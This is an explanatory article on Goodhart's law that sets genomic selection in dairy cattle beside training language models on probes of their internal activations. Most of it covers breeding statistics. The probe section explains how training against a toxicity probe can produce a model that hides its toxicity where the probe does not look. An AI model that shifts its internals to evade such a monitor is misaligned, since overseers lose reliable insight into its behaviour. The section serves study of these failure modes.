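# Goodhart's law in genomic selection and in AI training on model internals

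## How breeders select on DNA, how proxies fail, and how AI training can use internal signals

In genomic selection, breeders of animals and plants choose parents by a score computed from many positions across their DNA. The score predicts merit, such as how much milk a bull's daughters will give or how much a tree will yield. American dairy farming adopted the method early. The first official genomic evaluations of cattle there came out in January 2009, and within a few years, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, most matings used bulls whose only evaluation was genomic. Breeders of pigs, chickens, sheep and beef cattle followed, as did the large seed companies.

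A breeder who works this way selects on a proxy. The young bull has no daughters to milk yet, so the breeder scores him with a formula applied to his DNA. Proxies of every kind tend to become less useful when people optimize for them. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

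AI researchers now have a method similar to genomic selection. They can fit a small classifier, called a probe, to the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, then train the network on the probe's output. Breeders and AI researchers both optimize a measurement of something internal instead of the performance they care about. Breeders have done this for much longer and have kept good records of what went wrong.

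### From DNA readings to a breeding value

Breeders changed their stock greatly before anyone could read DNA cheaply. In *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules*, Johnsson (2023) describes a comparison of meat chickens raised on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds from a 1957 population averaged 0.9 kg and birds from a 2005 commercial line averaged 4.2 kg. Breeders made this change by measuring animals and their relatives, then using the measurements to estimate each animal's breeding value, the merit it passes on to its offspring. For a long time, it was unclear how DNA could improve on this. Many geneticists hoped to find the individual genes behind a trait and select on those, but most traits of economic interest turned out to depend on hundreds or thousands of genes, each with a small effect.

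Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, proposed skipping the search for genes and using the whole genome at once. The equipment to do this did not yet exist, and Hayes later told the genetics blog Genes to Genomes that the paper "sat in the cupboard" until chips that read thousands of DNA positions at a time came on the market.

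The procedure begins with a reference population, a group of animals or plants that have both DNA readings and trait records. A laboratory reads each member's DNA at tens of thousands of markers, positions where DNA differs between individuals. Habier, Tetens and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values*, used 3,863 German Holstein bulls and a chip of 54,001 markers, of which 40,588 passed quality checks. Bulls give no milk, so each bull's trait record was the yield of at least thirty daughters, corrected for their environment and their mothers. The researchers scored each marker 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies the bull carried of one of the marker's two variants, or alleles.

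A statistical model then estimates a weight for every marker, roughly the change in the trait that goes with one more copy of the allele. This is hard because there are far more markers than animals. Meuwissen and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated genome, where they could compare each prediction with the animal's true merit. They had to estimate about 50,000 effects from a limited number of records. Ordinary least squares could not estimate them all together, and when the researchers kept only the biggest effects, the estimates came out too large. The predictions correlated at only 0.32 with the true merit of the next generation. Breeders call this correlation between predicted and true breeding value accuracy, written r. A method that assumed every stretch of the genome contributes equally reached 0.73, although the assumption was far from true, and Bayesian methods that let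 the contribution vary between stretches reached 0.85.

The 0.32 is already a small example of Goodhart's law, because selecting the largest of thousands of noisy estimates largely means selecting those that chance has inflated most.

With the weights in hand, the breeder turns to the candidates. These are usually young animals that have a DNA reading and no trait record at all. A candidate's genomic breeding value is the sum, over all markers, of its allele count times the marker's weight:

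GEBV = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + x_Kβ_K

Here x is the count (0, 1 or 2), β the estimated weight and K the number of markers. Suppose there were only three markers, with weights of +4, −1 and +2 kg of milk, and a calf carried 2, 1 and 0 copies. Its score would be 8 − 1 + 0 = 7 kg above the baseline. Real scores add up tens of thousands of such terms, most of them tiny.

The breeder ranks the candidates, keeps the top ones as parents and starts again with their offspring. *From linear models to deep learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which the breeder adds the selected animals to the reference population once they have records of their own, then re-estimates the weights for the next generation. If the breeder skips the re-estimation, the scores become less accurate with each generation.

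### Why markers predict anything

Most markers have no effect on the trait. Johnsson describes them as indicators of ancestry, which breeders use "while remaining agnostic about their function". These markers predict merit for two reasons.

Markers can predict a trait partly through linkage disequilibrium, the statistical association between alleles at different positions. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so an animal that inherits a marker allele close to a causal variant (a DNA difference that changes the trait) probably inherits the variant too. The association weakens with distance. In the German Holsteins studied, the average squared correlation between two markers was 0.29 when they were 20,000 DNA letters apart and 0.07 at a million letters. Neighbouring markers on the chip were about 64,000 letters apart, with an average squared correlation of 0.22, so a typical marker is a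 rough proxy for nearby variants.

The other reason is that the forty thousand markers together show which animals are related, so a calf that shares a great deal of DNA with high-yielding bulls will score well even if no single marker tracks a causal variant. Habier and colleagues measured how much this contributes by building several reference sets with the same average size, 2,096 bulls. Some sets contained fathers, full brothers or half brothers of the bulls whose merit they wanted to predict, and others excluded all of these relatives. For all four traits, accuracy fell as the closest permitted relationship became more distant. They warned breeders that published accuracies might overstate how well the method will work in practice, because once farmers choose bulls young, close relatives with good records will no longer be available.

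The breeder sees one number and cannot tell how much of it comes from nearby causal variants and how much from kinship. For a long time the field considered this harmless. Johnsson quotes the pioneering quantitative geneticist Lush, who considered the inability to identify genes "almost no handicap to the breeder". Lush's claim has held up very well for predicting merit in the population that supplied the records, but selection changes that population.

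### The breeder's equation

Breeders calculate the pace of improvement with a short formula, which Berry, Bermingham and colleagues (2011), in *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle*, and many others use:

ΔG = i r σ / L

ΔG is the genetic gain per year. The selection intensity, i, measures how strict the breeder is, as the difference between the average score of the chosen parents and that of all candidates, in standard deviations. *Genomic selection and genetic gain for nut yield*, a study of Australian macadamia trees, gives i as 2.665 for a breeder who keeps 1% of the candidates and 2.338 for one who keeps 2.5%, so keeping the larger share lowers the intensity by about 12%. The accuracy, r, is the correlation already described. The genetic standard deviation, σ, measures how much the candidates truly differ in merit; if they were all alike, selection would produce no gain. L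 is the generation interval, the average age of the parents when their offspring are born, which Berry and colleagues put at about six years in Irish cattle.

Much of the appeal of genomic selection is that it shortens L. A dairy bull used to be about seven years old before enough of his daughters had milk records to judge him by. *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that breeders can now choose him at twelve months. In an invented but plausible example, i = 2 and σ = 500 kg of milk. A breeder who waits for the daughters' records might have r = 0.9 and L = 6, which gives a gain of 150 kg a year. A breeder who selects on DNA might have r = 0.7 and L = 2.5, which gives 280 kg a year. The second breeder's proxy is less accurate, but the shorter L more than makes up for it.

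Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, compared bulls of three dairy breeds in France before and after genomic selection was introduced. The generation interval shrank by a factor of 1.7 in Montbéliarde, 1.9 in Normande and 2 in Holstein, while annual gain rose by 50%, 71% and 33% respectively. According to the equation, halving the interval should have doubled the Holstein gain if i, r and σ had stayed the same. If the equation holds over so short a period, the product of i, r and σ in that breed must have fallen by about a third.

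Breeders can also calculate the expected gain without new performance records. *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour*, a study of hens that crowd on top of one another, does this for a breeder who keeps the 10% of birds with the lowest scores for the habit. The expected response is the average score of the chosen birds minus the average score of the flock. This calculation is sound if the model has scaled its scores correctly, but it uses only the proxy, and the first outside check comes when the offspring grow up.

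### Four ways for a proxy to fail

People apply Goodhart's law loosely, to failures that have little in common. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four forms. In the paper's setting, a regulator, meaning anyone who steers a system, has a true goal G that they cannot observe directly and uses a metric M as a proxy. The regulator admits only those states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. A breeder who uses a cut-off score fits this description closely. The states are animals, G is true breeding value, and M is the genomic score.

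In the regressional form, "selection for an imperfect proxy necessarily also selects for noise". A school that admits the ten highest scorers on an exam selects for luck as well as ability. In the simplest model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise. If G and the noise both follow a bell curve around zero, the expected value of G for a candidate with score m is r²m, where r is the correlation between M and G. With r² = 0.5, a pupil who scores 20 points above average is probably about 10 points above average in ability. This gap appears even if nobody cheats and nothing else changes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable, but it is also mild, since a pupil with a higher score is still likely to be more able.

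The breeder's equation already accounts for this loss. The chosen parents score i standard deviations of M above average, and since the standard deviation of M is σ/r, where σ is the standard deviation of G, their advantage in score is iσ/r. On average, a fraction r² of that advantage is real merit, so the expected advantage in merit is irσ. Evaluation models make the same correction by shrinking their scores toward the average. If a model shrinks them by the right amount, regressional Goodhart is already accounted for, and the breeder should get, on average, the merit the scores predict.

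No such correction is available for the extremal form, in which selection pushes things "into a region where old relationships no longer hold". One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. Someone who has learned from years of ordinary weather how the reading relates to storm damage will misjudge the damage in a hurricane, when the reading matters most. Sometimes the relationship itself changes at the extreme, as with the gauge. In other cases it was always curved, and the observer fitted a straight line to data from the middle of the range. Either way, the observer estimated r in ordinary conditions, which don't apply to the selected cases.

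In the causal form of Goodhart's law, "an action on the part of the regulator causes the collapse". An energy company may have an accurate model of where the wind blows hardest, but if it builds enough windmills there, they slow the wind. In the simplest case, the regulator changes the metric directly, as when a teacher raises marks by writing in higher ones. More often the regulator acts on a third variable that lies between the metric and the goal or influences both. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this form from the previous two by whether the regulator intervenes. Regressional and extremal effects require only a choice among existing states, while causal effects require changing those states. Breeding involves both. Choosing among calves already born is selection, but mating the chosen ones changes which combinations of alleles exist in the next generation, and the markers' weights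 depend on those combinations.

The remaining form is adversarial, in which "an agent with different goals than the regulator causes the collapse". In the stock example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly a legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and some people began to breed cobras. The bounty created their motive, but in other cases the agent already has its own goals and acts with the regulator's metric in mind.

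The adversarial form requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Without such an agent, a proxy may still fail completely, but the failure belongs to one of the other forms. An adversary also does its damage through those other forms, by adding to the noise, driving the system to an extreme, or interfering with the causes. A collapsed correlation therefore does not by itself show whether anyone was working against the regulator, and finding out requires looking at what caused the collapse.

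### Probes, and three ways to train with them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, or internals. In a language model (a network that produces text), a layer produces hundreds or thousands of these numbers for each word or part of a word, and nobody assigned them meanings in advance.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether the text is toxic or whether the model is stating something false. The simplest and most common kind is a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) fits a probe of this type on 80 labelled sentences and tests it on 20 others, using the average of the activations over each whole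 text as input. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Except for the final squashing step, a probe's score is calculated like a genomic breeding value. Both are weighted sums of many internal readings, with weights estimated from labelled cases and then applied to unlabelled ones. Both also raise similar doubts. A probe can do well because it has learned the task from its own labels, in which case its success is poor evidence about what the network had represented beforehand. Earlier probing literature raised this worry, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes it up again. An activation may also correlate with toxicity in the sample without helping to cause the model's toxic text.

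None of this puts pressure on the probe as long as we only use it for monitoring. Pressure starts when we use its readings in training, a practice so disputed that one critic calls it "The Most Forbidden Technique". We can do this in three ways, which differ in how directly the training acts on the model's internals.

The gentlest way to train on a probe is to use it to choose among finished outputs. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had a language model write five answers to each prompt and ran a toxicity probe on the activations behind each answer. They marked the answer with the lowest score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The probe is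 used only before training, so a change in the activations that leaves the answers' probabilities the same does not improve the training objective.

A probe can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model's answers are scored and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored high. In a common variant, the trainer samples several answers to the same prompt and updates the model on their relative rewards. Such training is on-policy when the current version of the model produces the answers, so the training data changes with the model, whereas the DPO pairs above stay fixed. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes as graders that need little compute to score a model's attempts to correct its own false statements. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) trains a system that answers questions from retrieved documents.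 Its reward combines the correctness of the answer with a penalty for the risk of fabrication, which a frozen classifier estimates from the model's attention signals.

It matters whose activations the probe reads. If it reads those of the model being trained, training will reinforce a change in them that raises the reward even if the text is no better, though training has to find that change by trial and error. Researchers can instead run the probe on a frozen copy, an earlier version of the model that processes the text but is not updated. The model being trained can then change its score only by writing something different.

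The most direct route sends the gradient through the probe. A gradient gives, for every weight in the network, the direction in which a small change would lower the training error. Since a probe is an ordinary differentiable formula, its output can simply join that error. Wehner and Fritz did this in a second experiment, with the total loss

L_total = L_LM + λ · p_probe(h)

where L_LM is the usual penalty for predicting text badly, h the activations, p_probe(h) the probe's estimate that they are toxic, and λ the strength of the extra term. They kept the probe itself fixed and let only the language model change. Each step of training then works out exactly how to shift the activations so that the probe reads a lower value. One solution is a model with less toxicity in it. Another is a model whose toxicity lies where this probe does not look, and the formula gives no preference to the first.

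DPO and reinforcement learning commonly include a KL penalty, which limits drift by growing as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the version from which training started. In DPO, a coefficient called β sets the penalty's strength, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

Breeding has no close equivalent of that last route. A calf's DNA stays the same whatever weights the breeder gives to its markers. Selection spreads any allele that raises the score, whether or not it raises merit, but only by choosing among genomes that chance and mating have produced. Training a neural network to improve a probe's score can also change the internals that the probe reads. It is debatable whether this makes the network an agent with its own goals, as the adversarial form requires, or is only a very thorough version of the other three forms.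 Breeders have seen their proxies fail for years even though nothing in a genome adapts against the predictor, and it is an open question whether that difference matters when applying their experience to training on a model's internals.

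## Young dairy bulls whose daughters fall short of the prediction

In 2008 Livestock Improvement Corporation (LIC), a New Zealand company that sells bull semen to dairy farmers, began to offer teams of two- and three-year-old bulls that it had chosen by their DNA. It sold them as "DNA Proven" beside its older "Daughter Proven" teams and charged NZ$5 a straw more than the usual price of about NZ$18. Spelman, Keehan and colleagues (2015), using figures up to 2011, report in *Application of Genomic Selection in the New Zealand Dairy Cattle Industry* that the bulls from the first two years proved worse than predicted once their daughters were producing milk. LIC credited the premium to the farmers who had paid it.

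Some shortfall follows from arithmetic alone. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and breeders can calculate its size before any daughter is born.

### The expected shortfall

In a simple model, a bull's raw score is P = G + e, where G is his true merit and e is the error. The variances of G and e add, so scores vary more than true merit does, and r² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true merit.

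The top scorers that a breeder keeps have an average score iσ_P above that of all candidates, and only the fraction r² of that advantage is merit. The rest is the shortfall:

shortfall = (1 − r²) i σ_P

Suppose true merit has a standard deviation of 100 points, accuracy is 0.7 and the breeder keeps the top 5% of candidates, for which i = 2.06. The scores then have a standard deviation of 100/0.7, or about 143. The chosen bulls score about 294 points above average, but their true merit is only about 144 above, so a breeder who took the raw scores at face value would overestimate their merit by about 150 points.

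Stricter selection increases the shortfall. If the breeder keeps only the top 1% of bulls, their average score rises to about 381 and the shortfall to 194. Their true merit also rises, to about 187, so the breeder is still better off.

### Shrinking the scores in advance

Livestock breeders solved this problem, in principle, long before they had DNA chips. Their standard method of evaluation, best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), pulls each animal's score toward the average, by an amount that depends on how much information there is about the animal. It hardly moves the score of a bull with a thousand milking daughters, and it moves a calf's a lot. In the simple model above, BLUP multiplies the raw score by r²:

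Ĝ = r²P

The bulls stay in the same order, so the breeder picks the same 5%. The scores now have a standard deviation of rσ_G, which is 70 points, so the chosen group's average score is 2.06 × 70, or about 144. This equals the group's average true merit.

Breeders check this property by fitting a line to a plot of true merit against predicted merit. The slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the predictions. Here the covariance is r²σ_G² = 4,900 and the variance of the predictions is 70² = 4,900, so the slope is 1. On average, each extra point of predicted merit comes with one extra point of true merit, both at the top of the list and in the middle.

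National evaluations publish scores that a model has already shrunk, so LIC's farmers should not have seen the 150-point kind of disappointment. A slope below 1 means that the model did not shrink the scores enough. It may assume that the markers capture more of the genetic differences than they do, overlook how selection narrows the differences between candidates, or use records that owners have inflated by giving favoured cows special care. If the slope in the example were 0.85, the group with a predicted merit of 144 would have a true merit of about 123.

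If the model has only exaggerated the differences between bulls, it still ranks young bulls of the same age correctly, so the inflation does no harm when a breeder chooses among them. The problem arises when the breeder compares young bulls with older ones already evaluated on their daughters. A young bull with an inflated score of 144 would rank above a proven bull with a reliable 130, even though the young bull's true merit is probably about 123. LIC's farmers faced this choice, and the young team was priced above the old one.

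LIC put 25 bulls in each DNA-proven team, more than in the daughter-proven teams, to reduce the risk from bulls with less reliable scores. In the example, a single bull's true merit varies around its prediction with a standard deviation of about 71 points. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the average of 25 bulls is only 14. But the slope of 0.85 implies a shortfall of about 21 points that is common to the whole team, so adding bulls doesn't reduce it.

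### Predicting bulls from old records

Dairy breeders can measure the slope by comparing a bull's predicted merit with the performance of his daughters, which is a more reliable measure. Interbull, the organisation that makes bull evaluations comparable between countries, set up a standard test, which Mäntysaari, Liu and VanRaden (2010) describe in *Interbull Validation Test for Genomic Evaluations*. A country that wants to share its genomic scores with others has to show that its scoring method would have predicted recent results.

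The country deletes the last four years of performance records and calculates every bull's genomic score from what remains. It then picks out the test bulls, which had no daughters in the older data and now have the equivalent of more than twenty. For these bulls it fits a line:

Y = b₀ + b₁ · GEBV + error

Here GEBV is the genomic score from the old data, and Y is the average yield of the bull's daughters, corrected for their environment and mothers. The regression gives more weight to bulls with more daughter information. If the scores are right on average, b₀ is 0, and if their spread is right, b₁ is 1. The country also runs the regression with the traditional pedigree score, and the genomic score should explain notably more of the variation between bulls.

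This is forward validation, because the model is fitted only to records older than the ones it predicts. Mäntysaari and colleagues worked out in an appendix how an unrepresentative sample of bulls distorts the result. Suppose a country has read the DNA of all its bulls except the quarter whose daughters did worst. The bulls with poor predictions that remain in the sample are mostly those that turned out better than expected, which raises the low end of the line and flattens it. If the predictions would explain 65% of the variation in a complete sample, the expected slope falls from 1 to 0.77 and the share explained falls to 50%, even though nothing is wrong with the model. The test therefore uses an expected slope below 1 when the bulls are not a fair sample.

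The test is also easier to pass for countries with few test bulls. A country passes if its slope lies within two standard errors of the expected value, and the standard error is larger when there are fewer bulls. With a standard error of 0.1, a slope of 0.81 would pass. Mäntysaari and colleagues suggested having more than 150 test bulls and thought small populations might need their own rules.

### Slopes and shortfalls in four countries

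Before the launch, LIC read the DNA of about 4,500 bulls, estimated the marker effects from those born before 2001 and tested the predictions on those born from 2001 to 2003 (Harris, Johnson and Spelman, 2008, *Selection in New Zealand and the implications for national genetic evaluation*). The test bulls came from a time when nobody selected on genomic scores.

New Zealand Animal Evaluation Limited, which oversees the national evaluation, added genomic information to it in 2009. A year later it found that the genomic scores were too high and advised subtracting 15 to 30 points from them on Breeding Worth, the main national index. In 2011 it based the correction on the bull's breed, ancestry and merit, and most corrections then lay between 20 and 40 points. That year it also took genomic information out of the main index and kept it in a secondary one. Spelman and colleagues put the average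 advantage of the DNA-proven teams over the daughter-proven teams at about 25 points, or two and a half years of breeding progress. They do not say whether this figure includes the correction. If it does not, the correction would cancel most or all of the advantage.

LIC then reran the predictions for bulls born in 2005 and 2006, the birth years of the two- and three-year-olds it sold in 2008. It withheld the records of these bulls' daughters, predicted the bulls' breeding values by three methods and compared the results with the daughter-based evaluations. The first method was the traditional parent average, the mean of the two parents' breeding values. The second was the two-step method then in use, which calculates a genomic score and afterwards blends in pedigree information about ancestors that were not genotyped. The third, the single-step method, combines DNA, pedigree and performance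 data in one set of equations.

| Method | Slope, KiwiCross (crossbred) | Slope, Holstein-Friesian | Slope, Jersey | Squared correlation with later evaluation, average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent average | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Two-step genomic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Single-step genomic | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

The last column averages Spelman and colleagues' results for milk volume, fat and protein in each of the three breeds. The two-step score ranked the bulls better than the parent average did, but it overstated the differences between them much more. Farmers who bought the DNA-proven bulls therefore had a better guide for choosing among bulls, but less accurate estimates of how good each one was.

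Uneven sampling probably explains little of the low slopes, since LIC had read the DNA of every bull it had tested on daughters since 1995. The single-step method used the same bulls and brought the slopes for two of the three breeds close to 1, which suggests that the low slopes came from how the two-step method combined its information. The Jersey slope, at 0.86, was still clearly below 1. These results call for some caution because LIC tried the new method on bulls whose results it already knew.

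Spelman, Hayes and Berry (2013), in *Use of molecular technologies for the advancement of animal breeding*, report that Ireland's first genomic scores were also too high and that Ireland, like New Zealand, introduced a correction. Australia had included a correction from the beginning, but its official scores were newer, so there had been less chance to find out whether the correction was big enough.

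Canadian figures show that young bulls also fell short of their parent averages, the basis for choosing them before genomic selection, and by more than they fell short of their genomic scores. According to the Canadian Dairy Network, which ran the country's evaluations, young bulls' parent averages a year before their first official daughter-based evaluation were 393 points too high on the national profit index. Their genomic scores were 149 points too high, an overestimate 62% smaller. These are average gaps in index points, so they cannot be compared with the slopes above.

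The top-ranked young bulls, which farmers want most, tended to end up with daughter-based evaluations below their original genomic ones. *Assessing the bias in top GPA bulls* (Sargolzaei, Chesnais and Schenkel, 2012) measured this drop for the top 100 Canadian bulls across birth years and for the top 35 within a birth year. By the first half of 2014, young genomic bulls had nearly 57% of Canada's market for artificial insemination, and the Canadian Dairy Network acknowledged that their scores had historically been too high. It attributed this partly to biases in the traditional evaluations used to calculate the genomic scores.

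The traditional evaluations cause a second difficulty because genomic scores are tested against them. A pedigree model assumes that calves differ from their parents' average by chance and that these differences cancel out. This assumption fails when a company reads the DNA of many calves and tests only the promising ones. The model has no record of the rejected calves, so it underestimates the chosen ones. Mäntysaari and colleagues warned in 2010 that selection on genomic scores would make national evaluations underestimate genetic progress. *Validation of genomic and genetic evaluations in 305d production traits* (2017), a study of Nordic Holsteins, called validation that relies on the traditional models increasingly unsuitable. In recent data, a slope below 1 can therefore come from predictions that are too high or from daughter-based evaluations that are too low. This objection applies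 much less to the New Zealand bulls of 2005 and 2006, which were born before genomic selection began there.

### Why cross-validation can look better than it should

Forward validation needs years of records that a young breeding programme may not have. Researchers often use cross-validation instead. They split the existing records at random into, say, five parts, estimate the marker weights from four, predict the fifth and repeat until they have predicted every part. They usually report a correlation as the accuracy.

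Plant breeders have tested increasingly complex genomic prediction models on many crops, and they judge the models almost entirely by cross-validation. In his 2025 talk *Goodhardt’s law and plant breeding*, Dan Runcie of the University of California, Davis, argued that this practice has turned accuracy into a target. He suspects that many of the resulting improvements raise the measured accuracy without raising genetic gain. His evidence was a literature survey and simulations, and he called the results preliminary.

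One of them is kinship. In a population of many full-sibling families whose parents are unrelated and not inbred, half of the genetic variance lies between families and half within them. A predictor that returned only each family's exact average would have an accuracy of √0.5, or 0.71. Splitting the plants randomly into training and test sets makes this accuracy easy to achieve, because nearly every test plant has siblings in the training set. The predictor gives all siblings in a family the same score, so a breeder who has already found the best family cannot use it to choose among the members. A new model that only estimates family averages slightly better would have higher accuracy but would not help this breeder.

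Random splitting also puts plants from the same field and season in both the training and test sets, so an allele that helps in a wet year appears to be good in general. LIC had a similar problem when it exchanged DNA data with Ireland and Australia to enlarge its reference population. The data were less useful than hoped because bulls' genetic merit depends partly on the conditions in which their daughters live.

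Choosing between models is also selection on a noisy score. Suppose researchers compare twenty models that all have a true accuracy of 0.50, and each cross-validation result has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best result will be about 0.56 on average, and the researchers will publish a model that is no better than the others. This is also why the top bulls fall short of their predictions. In practice the effect will usually be smaller, because all the models use the same records and so their errors are not independent.

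A correlation also does not show whether predictions exaggerate the differences between bulls. If we doubled every bull's predicted advantage, the correlation with true merit would stay the same, but the slope would fall by half. New Zealand's two-step score had better correlations and worse slopes, so a breeder who looked only at correlations would have seen the score as a clear improvement.

Even a forward test can let later information into the training data. Olson, VanRaden and Tooker, in *Differences among methods to validate genomic evaluations for dairy cattle*, explain that Interbull allowed two versions. A country could train its predictor on bulls' evaluations from four years earlier or on their current ones. Using the current ones is simpler and sometimes the only option, but a bull's current evaluation draws on all his relatives, including sons that may be among the test bulls.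 Mäntysaari and colleagues accepted this version as an exception and cautioned that it does not reflect the true accuracy.

### The shortfall beside the faster gain

Breeders accepted these shortfalls because genomic selection sped up progress. In *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016) found that the yearly gain in yield traits rose by about 50 to 100% in US Holsteins. The gain rose threefold to fourfold for fertility, lifespan and an indicator of udder health. These three traits had worsened over time in the breed, and progress in them had been close to zero. Geneticists had expected the method to help most with traits like these, which have low heritability, meaning that genes account for only a small part of the differences between cows.

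Much of the increase came from younger parents. Breeders calculate a dairy population's yearly genetic gain by adding up the genetic superiority of the fathers of bulls, mothers of bulls, fathers of cows and mothers of cows, then dividing by the sum of the four generation intervals. *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits*, a study of Korean Holsteins, gives the American intervals before genomic selection as about 7 years for both kinds of fathers and 4 for both kinds of mothers. After five years of genomic selection, they were about 3 years for the fathers of bulls, 5 for the fathers of cows, 3 for the mothers of bulls and 3.6 for the mothers of cows. The sum fell from 22 years to 14.6. Even if the parents were no better chosen than before, that would raise the yearly gain by about half, which is the lower end of the increase for yield.

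Nobody can observe genetic progress directly, so these gains are also estimates and may be inflated. If the old rate of gain in yield were correct but the new rate had to be multiplied by a slope of 0.85, an increase of 50 to 100% would become about 28 to 70%. With 0.68, the worst slope in the New Zealand comparison, it would be only 2 to 36%, and the threefold gain in the low-heritability traits would shrink to about twofold. This discount is harsh because it applies to all of the new progress, including what came through older bulls with many daughters, and to none of the old, even though Canada's parent averages, which breeders relied on before genomic scores, were further off than those scores.

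## Prediction accuracy over generations without new records

A breeder who has estimated the marker weights once can keep using them to score new animals indefinitely. Part of the appeal of genomic selection, when Meuwissen and colleagues proposed it, was that breeders could stop recording traits that are expensive to measure if the weights stayed accurate. Wolc, Arango and colleagues (2011) call that hope unrealistic in *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*. They followed a line of laying hens for five generations and found that the scores became much less accurate without new records, with the largest drop at the start.

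The dairy bulls fell short because selection favours animals whose scores are inflated by chance, which would happen even if the marker weights stayed valid. In the hens, the weights went out of date because each generation of breeding reshuffles which animals carry both a marker allele and the causal variant it stands in for. This looks like the causal form of Goodhart's law, although some of the decline would happen even without selection.

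### The arithmetic of linkage decay

Suppose a marker has an allele A and a nearby causal variant has a favourable allele B. Geneticists measure the association between them with D, which is how often A and B occur on the same copy of a chromosome, minus how often they would do so by coincidence:

D = P(AB) − P(A)P(B)

An animal has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. When it makes an egg or sperm cell, the two copies swap stretches of DNA. The recombination fraction, c, is the chance that the cell ends up with one parent's allele at the first position and the other parent's allele at the second. With probability 1 − c the animal passes on a combination it inherited whole. With probability c it passes on a new combination, and if the animal's parents mated at random, the two alleles in it are independent. So in the next generation

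P′(AB) = (1 − c)P(AB) + cP(A)P(B)

Subtracting P(A)P(B) from both sides gives D′ = (1 − c)D. After t generations,

D_t = (1 − c)^t D_0

The distances in this table assume that one million DNA letters correspond to a recombination fraction of about 0.01, a common approximation for cattle.

| Recombination fraction | Rough distance between marker and variant | D left after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
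|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 million letters | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10 million letters | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.5 | Different chromosomes | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

If allele frequencies stay the same, the correct weight for a marker shrinks in proportion to D. Suppose a breeder estimated a weight of 6 kg of milk for a marker with c = 0.1. Ten generations later the correct weight is about 2.1 kg, but the old formula still adds 6 kg for every copy.

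By this arithmetic, predictions from a modern chip should lose accuracy slowly. Neighbouring markers in the German Holstein study were about 64,000 letters apart, so c between them is roughly 0.0006, and more than 99% of the association would remain after ten generations. The first simulations also suggested a slow decline. In the simulation by Meuwissen and colleagues, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.72 over five generations without new records, or about 3% per generation, according to *Determining the stability of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values* (Hollifield, Lourenco and colleagues, 2021). But that simulated population was not under selection, and a few major genes explained most of the differences between animals.

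### Kinship and distant associations fade faster

Real accuracies fall faster partly because much of a genomic score reflects kinship. A calf shares half of its DNA with a parent in the reference population, but only a quarter with a grandparent. A prediction based on pedigree alone should keep only √0.5, or about 71%, of its accuracy each generation. An accuracy of 0.43 would fall to 0.30 after one generation, 0.21 after two, and about 0.11 after four.

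Habier had shown this in simulations in 2007, three years before the Holstein study. Wolc and colleagues report that in those simulations 1,000 to 2,000 markers were enough to capture most family relationships. Capturing the linkage between markers and nearby variants required a denser set, but the accuracy that came from linkage lasted longer. When a breeder stops recording, accuracy should therefore drop steeply at first, as the family information is lost, and then decline more slowly.

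Markers can also pick up the effects of variants far away, even on other chromosomes. Breeding populations descend from few ancestors, so some distant pairs of alleles are associated by chance. These associations are weak but numerous. Boichard, Fritz and colleagues measured them in six French dairy breeds in *Erosion of estimated genomic breeding values with generations* (2025). The correlation between markers on different chromosomes exceeded 0.05 in about 2.7% of pairs in the Holstein and 34% in the Vosgienne, a small mountain breed.

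Boichard and colleagues tested how much of a genomic score depends on causal variants that are far from the markers. They took the real genotypes of about 69,000 Normande cows, simulated a trait with causal variants scattered over five chromosomes, and calculated how much each variant contributed to each marker's weight. Variants more than 20 million base pairs from the marker or on another chromosome made up about 7% of the total contribution when the trait had 100 causal variants, and about 25% when it had 500.

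Any association between chromosomes halves each generation. New associations arise by chance, so the average level in the breed hardly changes, but they arise between different pairs, and the breeder's old weights do not include them. Boichard and colleagues estimated the resulting loss in two ways. They multiplied each variant's contribution to a marker by 1 − c, as in the decay law. They also simulated a new generation of 50,000 calves and compared the calves' scores under the old weights and fresh ones. The slopes were 0.87 and 0.84, so the best candidates would be about 15% worse than their first genomic score suggests.

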